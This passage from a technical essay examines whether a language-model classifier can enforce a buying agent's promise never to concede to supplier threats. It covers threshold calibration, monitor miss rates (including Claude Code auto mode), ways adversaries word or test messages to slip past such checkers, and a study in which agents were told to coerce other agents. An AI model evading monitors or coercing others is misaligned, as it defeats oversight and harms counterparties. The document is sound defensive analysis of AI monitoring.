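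The labels also contain errors. In *Verifiable Agent Insurance*, two labellers agreed on 27 of 30 runs before discussing them. Most runs contained no violation, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labellers would probably disagree about threats too, unless the parties had already agreed on the baseline.

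*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a simple loop for improving a judge: run it on cases that experts have labelled, study the disagreements, revise its prompt and repeat. The final measurement should use separate cases, because the revisions in effect fit the prompt to the original ones.

The cases should also be recent. In Li's study, the share of bad code changes that GPT-6 Sol accepted ranged from 2% to 69%, depending on which agent wrote them. All three judges in the main analysis tended to accept more bad changes from more capable agents, even on the same bugs. When Li used error rates from an agent's old version to correct the judges' scores for its new version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

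The false-alarm rate can shift in the same way. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) used one unchanged text-similarity classifier on replies from two OpenAI models. The classifier wrongly flagged 15 of 192 authorised replies from GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol.

For commitment (e), the text comes from suppliers. If S-14 replaces the model that writes its messages, the classifier's error rates may change without the manufacturer knowing. The manufacturer should therefore keep labelling a sample of new messages for as long as it uses the classifier.

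### Setting the threshold

A judge's yes-or-no verdict depends on an implicit threshold that nobody chose for the task. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a judge's default verdict blocked 6% of legitimate tool calls and missed the only attack. One attack isn't enough to estimate the miss rate reliably, but the paper rightly recommends deciding how many false blocks are acceptable and then choosing the threshold to fit.

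One way to set the threshold is to compare the costs of the two errors. In the example with S-14, conceding to the polite threat cost the manufacturer 600, while freezing the bid after the outside offer lost it a gain of 1,800. On those figures alone, the checker should freeze the bid only when a message is more than 75% likely to be a threat. But a buyer that concedes once may invite more threats. If each concession leads to two more of the same size, its full cost is 1,800 and the threshold falls to 50%. This method works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and the judge in *Silent Failures* was often wrong when it was most confident.

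*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold without treating the scores as probabilities. The builder collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

```
k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down
```

With 39 known violations and a target of 10%, *k* is 4, so the checker blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fourth-lowest violation. If a new violation resembles the other 39, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The checker misses it only if it takes one of the lowest four places, so the probability of a miss is 4 in 40, or 10%.

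This reasoning depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new violation and the old ones were equally likely to come in any order. A poor judge gets the same miss rate as a good one but blocks far more permitted actions. The 10% is an average over possible sets of labelled cases, so a builder with an unlucky set may have a higher miss rate.

Ray's experiment had too few violations to set a useful threshold at a 5% target. Ray repeatedly split the 35 attacker goals in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. Each half held only 17 or 18 violations, and at that target the method needs at least 19 for *k* to be above zero. With *k* at zero, all 23 judges had to block everything. At a 10% target, *k* was 1, so the lowest-scoring violation set the threshold. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, then missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of permitted requests.

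These results are partly due to the small sample, as Ray notes, and more violations would allow a less extreme threshold. The judges also saw only short instructions without context. Results varied widely between test sets. At the same 10% target, the model Qwen2.5-7B wrongly blocked 3% of permitted actions in one small set and 94% in another.

Ray's basic method needs far more data to limit misses over a whole negotiation than on a single proposal. To keep the chance of any miss in 50 proposals below 5%, it divides the target by 50, which gives 0.1% per proposal and requires at least 999 known violations. Treating each past negotiation as one case avoids the division, so 19 negotiations could be enough to set a threshold. But they would have to be exchangeable with future ones, and a threshold based on so few cases could still be very strict.

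A checker can also meet an overall target and still have a serious weakness. If 10% of threats are polite and the checker misses half of those but none of the others, its overall miss rate is 5%. Suppliers would soon learn to word their threats politely to get them past the checker. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tool calls by calibrating separately for each type of field, so that good results on harmless fields can't offset errors on dangerous ones. A builder could likewise calibrate separately on polite threats, but would need enough examples of them.

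Exchangeability is hard to defend in bargaining, because suppliers change their wording as they learn what works. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that fixed thresholds missed their error target in 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another, in tasks such as question answering. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose handling changing conditions by continually updating the evidence about each possible threshold. They designed this method for models whose answers a program can verify, but a negotiation rarely reveals whether an ambiguous message was a threat.

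### Testing with the agent running

The measurements so far test the checker on a fixed list of cases, but in use, each block also changes what the agent does next. Suppose the checker freezes the bid at 104 after a threat. The agent might stop there, or offer to pay in advance, which is also a concession but leaves the unit price unchanged. We can't tell which it would do from recorded negotiations without a checker. Ray proves this in general with two systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked and whose judges have identical error rates. After a block, one system ends safely, while the other may propose a new violation.

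Ray then ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks containing planted instructions, once without a checker and once with each of two judges deciding on every tool call. The agent and both judges were small models.

| | No checker | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

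The strict judge stopped nearly all attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a checker, yet the strict judge cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient judge's effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

In a second run of 389 tasks, outcomes were compared task by task. With the strict judge added, 34 attacks changed from success to failure and 5 from failure to success. With the lenient judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking diverted the agent into different attacks. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because results also varied slightly between runs with the same settings, but a test on fixed cases could not have revealed any of them.

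A checker can use this feedback if it remembers its own decisions. In a small mathematical example, Ray lets an agent make a second proposal after a block. The judge always gives the second proposal the same score, but that proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one scored high and only 2% if it scored low. With the risk of a violation limited to 5%, the best checker with a memory wrongly blocks 0.55 proposals per episode on average, compared with 1.14 for the best single fixed threshold.

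Before relying on a checker for commitment (e), a builder should run complete negotiations with and without it, using the same suppliers and parts. The builder should count concessions of every kind, including advance payment and longer contracts, as well as the good deals that the checker prevented.

### When the other side writes the text

A party who controls the text a judge reads can raise the judge's miss rate. Ray measured a clear increase in 8 of 11 judges. Under commitment (e), the supplier controls that text.

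Ray gives an upper limit on the resulting risk. Suppose calibration on ordinary cases has kept the chance of a missed violation in a negotiation to δ. Let H be the number of proposals, and let η be the most that an adversary's changes to the text can add to the miss rate on any one of them. Then:

```
chance of a missed violation  ≤  δ + H × η
```

With δ at 5% and 50 proposals, the limit is 10% if η is 0.1%, and 55% if η is 1%. When η is about 2%, the limit reaches 100% and provides no guarantee. The true risk may be much lower, since the formula allows for a violation at every step. But the supplier decides how often to make threats, so the builder can't count on violations staying at 2% of proposals.

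A stricter threshold can restore the original limit if η is less than δ/H, which here is 0.1%. The builder would also have to know that no permitted change to the text could do more damage than that. Testing a set of rewordings shows only that η is at least as large as the worst effect found, and Ray lists how to prove an upper limit as an open problem. The price cap and the monthly limit avoid this problem because their rules don't use the supplier's messages.

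## What the other party must trust when the checker contains a model

A supplier who reads the price cap can predict how the checker will treat any bid. The supplier can predict less from reading the rule for commitment (e), never conceding to a threat, because that rule freezes the bid only if a model classifies a message as a threat. If supplier S-14 is considering a threat, it will want to know how likely the model is to miss it. If it only wants to sell parts, it needs to know how often the model mistakes an ordinary message for a threat.

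### What S-14 can still read

Most of the checker is still ordinary code. Suppose it examines S-14's polite threat and writes this entry in a log that both sides can see:

```
message:    from S-14, 2026-12-04 10:42
model sees: the message; owed[S-14] = 2 deliveries
question:   "Does this message say or imply that the
             supplier will withhold these deliveries
             unless the buyer agrees?"
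model:      threat classifier, version 3
answer:     yes
effect:     ceiling[S-14] = 104
```

S-14 can learn from the code when the checker calls the model, what text the model receives and what follows from each answer. It can use the log to confirm that the checker ran as written. It cannot learn from either why the model answered "yes" or how the model will answer a new message. Asking the model for its reasons would not settle this, because the explanation is another output of the same network and may not describe what produced the answer.

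### Checkers that combine fixed rules with a model

Companies already offer checkers of this mixed kind. Google Cloud lets customers write "semantic governance policies" for their agents in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. According to its documentation, the system works as follows:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and a gateway intercepts it.
2. The gateway sends the proposed call, the written rules and the chat history to a policy engine.
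3. A language model in the engine judges whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
4. If the call passes both tests, it goes ahead. Otherwise the gateway removes it and returns a written reason to the agent.

Nothing translates the rules into a formal language. The documentation tells customers to keep their conventional access controls, which the policies do not replace. It also warns that a language model handles "$50 limit" better than "reasonable" or "expensive". By that standard, a list of what S-14 owes is a much better rule than one that relies on the word "threat". The refund limit doesn't need a model, because an action filter can compare two numbers without error.

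Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode that divides the work between fixed rules and a classifier, which takes over most of the approvals that a person used to give. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the rules first allow edits to files inside the user's project and tools that only read data. The classifier judges the remaining actions in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, tuned to block too much, wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic. A slower check then reconsiders the actions that the quick one flagged. Adding this second check cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on a set of real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

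The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. A bargaining checker can also hide the agent's explanations from its classifier, but the classifier has to read the supplier's message, which is hostile text when it contains a threat.

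Both products also rely on what the user tells them, which causes a problem in bargaining. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids launching a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The user writes that a manager has approved, and the engine allows the launch. This may be acceptable when the rule protects the user's own company. But under commitment (e) the manufacturer is both the user and the party that made the promise, so its staff could lift a freeze by telling the model that S-14's message was friendly. To prevent this, the classifier should not receive messages from the manufacturer's staff.

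Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes stricter rules called "hard denies", which cover commands the classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. The user can still switch auto mode off and run the command. A supplier would need assurance that the manufacturer can't switch off its checker in the same way, or at least can't do so unnoticed.

In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes running fixed rules first and having the model examine only the actions they allow. The model can block an action or refer it to a named person, but it cannot approve one that a fixed rule has refused. The proposal also calls for a log that reveals tampering and a published statement of which guarantees the system enforces. Haryanto has not tested the design, but under this ordering the price cap of 110 holds whatever the model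 outputs.

### The case that the checker has lost its point

The objection to using a model for commitment (e) is serious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that no specification states what a language model must allow, so nobody can prove that the model will apply the intended policy consistently.

The paper adds that fixed rules are safe to tighten, because everything they forbade before stays forbidden. A retrained classifier, however, may allow things it used to block. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Anthropic reports that, on attacks it had never seen, the revised version caught about half of those the old one missed, but also missed about 2% of those the old one caught. A builder could avoid such losses by running both versions and freezing the bid if either detects a threat,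 though this would add false alarms.

Recognising a threat may also require nearly as much understanding of language as bargaining does. "We would love to keep last month's orders moving" looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know about the overdue deliveries or misses what the next sentence implies. The supplier wanted a readable program because it couldn't inspect the agent's network. If the program depends on a second network of similar ability, the supplier can't inspect that one either.

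The two networks may also make the same mistakes, most obviously if one model does both jobs, as in the three-step method that Oesterheld and colleagues tested. But using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another test, sharing a developer or a base architecture raised this agreement by 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

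Buying the classifier from another company may therefore help little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two replies was better and measured the correlation of their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. The correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. A different type of classifier may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for such decisions.

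To see what this could mean for commitment (e), suppose that the agent and the classifier each fail to recognise 10% of threats. The chance that both fail on the same threat is:

```
0.1 × 0.1  +  correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

no correlation:          1.0%
correlation of 0.42:     4.8%
```

With the correlation, the agent also fails to recognise 48%, rather than 10%, of the threats that the classifier misses. It would treat these threats as ordinary reasons to raise its bid, and these are the cases in which the manufacturer needs the classifier.

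### What a separate classifier still offers

The agent can write anything and make any bid its tools allow, whereas the classifier outputs only "yes" or "no" to one question, and that output can only freeze a bid or leave it alone. S-14 needs to know how often the classifier gets this question wrong, but doesn't need to understand everything its network could do. Even a large classifier that is as opaque as the agent can therefore be much easier to test.

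Test results are useful only if the model stays the same, so the manufacturer should freeze it and S-14 should be able to confirm that it has. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a way to do this using a protected area of a server. Neither the server's owner nor anyone else can alter a program there without detection. Adapted to bargaining, it would work like this:

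1. The manufacturer loads the published checker into the protected area, which computes a *hash* of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The manufacturer then loads its private agent, and the checker controls what the agent can send.
3. With each bid, the protected area issues a signed statement that contains the checker's hash and a hash of the supplier's message and the bid.
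4. S-14 calculates the same hashes from the published code and its own copy of the messages, and compares them.

Jin and colleagues simulated changes to the checker's code, the signed statement and the agent's reply, and the comparison detected every change. Running in the protected area made replies 25% to 38% slower and raised the server's cost from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour. The delay and added cost would hardly matter when buying parts.

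A valid signature shows which checker ran, but not whether it works well. One of the guard models in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe content, and Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their method as proof of safety. That model also ran on an outside service, so the signature covered the code that called it but not the model itself. The manufacturer would have to run the classifier inside the protected area to give a stronger guarantee. Even then, the signature couldn't rule out a higher offer made by telephone.

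The classifier can be tested separately, but the result depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. The table compares the paper's result with others for the same product.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions (Anthropic) | 17% |
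| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| 253 actions after vague requests, some harmless (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |
| 1,053 planted commands (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements (Anthropic) | 7% |

Anthropic published the last two results several months after the others, so some of the differences reflect changes to the classifier. But most of the gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues attribute it to the different workload and don't think the two figures conflict. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

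Part of the 81% miss rate came from the fixed rules rather than the model's judgement. About 37% of the actions were edits inside the project, which the rules allowed without sending them to the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the actions it did check. Anyone could have found the gap in the rules by reading Anthropic's description of them, which suggests that the readable part of a mixed checker deserves as much attention as the model. A bargaining checker would have a similar gap if its classifier checked messages but not their attachments.

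Finally, a third party can choose the classifier. The manufacturer shouldn't choose it alone, because frequent false alarms would give its agent an excuse not to raise bids. S-14 shouldn't either, since it might prefer a classifier that misses threats. Apollo's work on auto mode shows how an independent tester could help both sides. Apollo shared some successful attacks so the developer could fix the weaknesses, and withheld others to test whether the fixes worked on attacks the developer hadn't seen.

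### When a threat is worth making

A miss rate doesn't by itself tell S-14 whether threats are worthwhile. Suppose that a concession would bring S-14 a gain of 100 and that making a threat costs it 8, whether or not the threat works. Threatening then pays if the chance of a concession is above 8%. To succeed, the threat must first get past the classifier, and the agent must then give way. Suppose the agent gives way to 60% of the threats that the classifier misses:

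| Wording | Miss rate | Chance of a concession | Average profit from threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of past threats | 5% | 3% | −5 |
| Chosen to get past the classifier | 30% | 18% | +10 |

The break-even miss rate is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13%. The manufacturer has to keep the miss rate below that for the most evasive wording S-14 can find, because S-14 chooses its own words and would use the ones most likely to work. A test on typical threats would suggest that the commitment deters S-14, but it wouldn't measure the miss rate for that wording.

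A classifier can realistically miss far more messages when the wording is evasive than when it is typical. *Harder to Defend* (2026) tested Qwen3 models as detectors of toxic messages in Chinese. The version with 14 billion parameters missed 42% of messages from public datasets and 65% of messages that the researchers had reworded to obscure their meaning. A version more than twice as large still missed 51% of the reworded messages. Detecting toxic messages differs from detecting commercial threats, and newer models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume a larger classifier will solve the problem.

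Publishing the classifier makes evasion easier, because S-14 can use a copy to try different wordings in private and send only one that passes. Reading the price cap gives it no way around the cap. If each wording independently has a 5% chance of passing, three attempts give S-14 a 14% chance of finding one that does, which is enough to make threats worthwhile. Real attempts would not be independent, but S-14 could learn from each failure. The risk of evasion is a reason to let a third party hold the classifier and publish only the test results, although S-14 would then have to trust the third party.

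The 60% concession rate is an assumption, and some evidence suggests that AI agents concede less often. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent asked another to approve requests that deserved rejection. Telling the first agent to use coercion raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points. In the runs where it did use coercion and followed its other instructions, the increase was about 15 points. Some of this increase may have come from extra chances to approve, because these runs continued after a refusal and the comparison runs did not. When agents negotiated a meeting time, talks that ended without agreement largely offset the gains from coercion.

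If the agent gave way to only 6% of threats, S-14 would have no incentive to threaten it, even without a checker. At 15%, S-14 would have one without a checker, but a classifier that missed fewer than 53% of threats would deter it. However, Smith and colleagues measured the effect of coercion in general, and most of the models that used it made explicit threats. The calculation should use the agent's concession rate for threats that the classifier misses, which are probably the subtle ones. If the agent also fails to recognize those threats, it could concede to them much more often than to threats in general. A builder can measure this rate directly by presenting the agent with threats that got past the classifier.

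### What honest suppliers lose

The freeze itself also discourages threats, because a supplier caught making one gives up any increase it might have won by ordinary haggling. Suppose that ordinary haggling is worth 20 to S-14 if the bid stays unfrozen. Let *m* be the chance that the classifier misses a threat, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags an honest message. S-14's average gains are then:

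```
honest message:   (1 − f) × 20
threat:           m × (60 + 20) − 8
```

With a miss rate of 30%, a threat is worth 16. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of honest messages, an honest message is worth 18, so S-14 does better by being honest, even though the same threat was worthwhile in the earlier calculation. If the classifier wrongly flags 30%, an honest message is worth only 14, and S-14 does better by making the threat. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more threats can therefore weaken deterrence if the classifier also flags too many honest messages.

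False alarms also affect suppliers that would never make a threat. A supplier that expects a freeze may start with a higher price or sell to another buyer. The manufacturer loses too, as in the earlier example of the outside offer.

Showing the classifier more of the facts can reduce both kinds of error. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tests this with commands whose effects depend on files that the command's text doesn't show. Each dangerous task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless files. Checkers that relied on the text tended to block both tasks or neither. The paper's own system first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed a model what had changed. With this system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, and only 1% of the safe twins were blocked.

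Twins would still make a good test for commitment (e), even though a checker can't try out a bid and then take it back. The tester would send the classifier the same message twice, once with a contract that makes it a threat and once with one that makes it an ordinary offer. If the classifier gives the same answer both times, it isn't taking the contract into account.

Some false alarms will remain, so S-14 needs a way to contest a freeze. In auto mode, a false block usually does little harm because the agent can try another approach, and a person steps in after repeated blocks. But a freeze on a bid lasts for the rest of the talks. A human reviewer could lift it, but people who review too many cases become careless. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the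 time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. They weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a reviewer will probably do better judging a few contested freezes than checking every message.

### Questions for the supplier to ask

Before relying on commitment (e), S-14 should ask for specific documents and numbers. The 13% limit in the table comes from the example above. A real supplier would calculate its own limit from what a concession is worth and what a threat costs.

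| Question | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which promises hold whatever the model answers? | The fixed rules, and the code showing that the model can't override them |
| What does the model read, and who can influence it? | The full prompt, a list of its inputs, and confirmation that the buyer's staff and agent can't lift a freeze by writing to it |
| Is the model in use the one that somebody tested? | The model's hash, and a signed statement with each bid |
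| How often does it miss threats worded to get past it? | An independent tester's miss rate and the number of cases. To support a limit of 13% with 95% confidence, the tester needs at least 21 threats with no misses |
| How often does the agent give way to threats that the model misses? | The concession rate in complete negotiations, using only those threats |
| How often does it freeze the bid of an honest supplier? | The false-alarm rate per negotiation, and separate results for twins |
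| What happens when the buyer changes the model? | Advance notice, and new test results that include threats the old version caught |
| Who can correct a mistaken freeze? | The name of an independent reviewer, a deadline for the decision, and the number of freezes that the reviewer has overturned |
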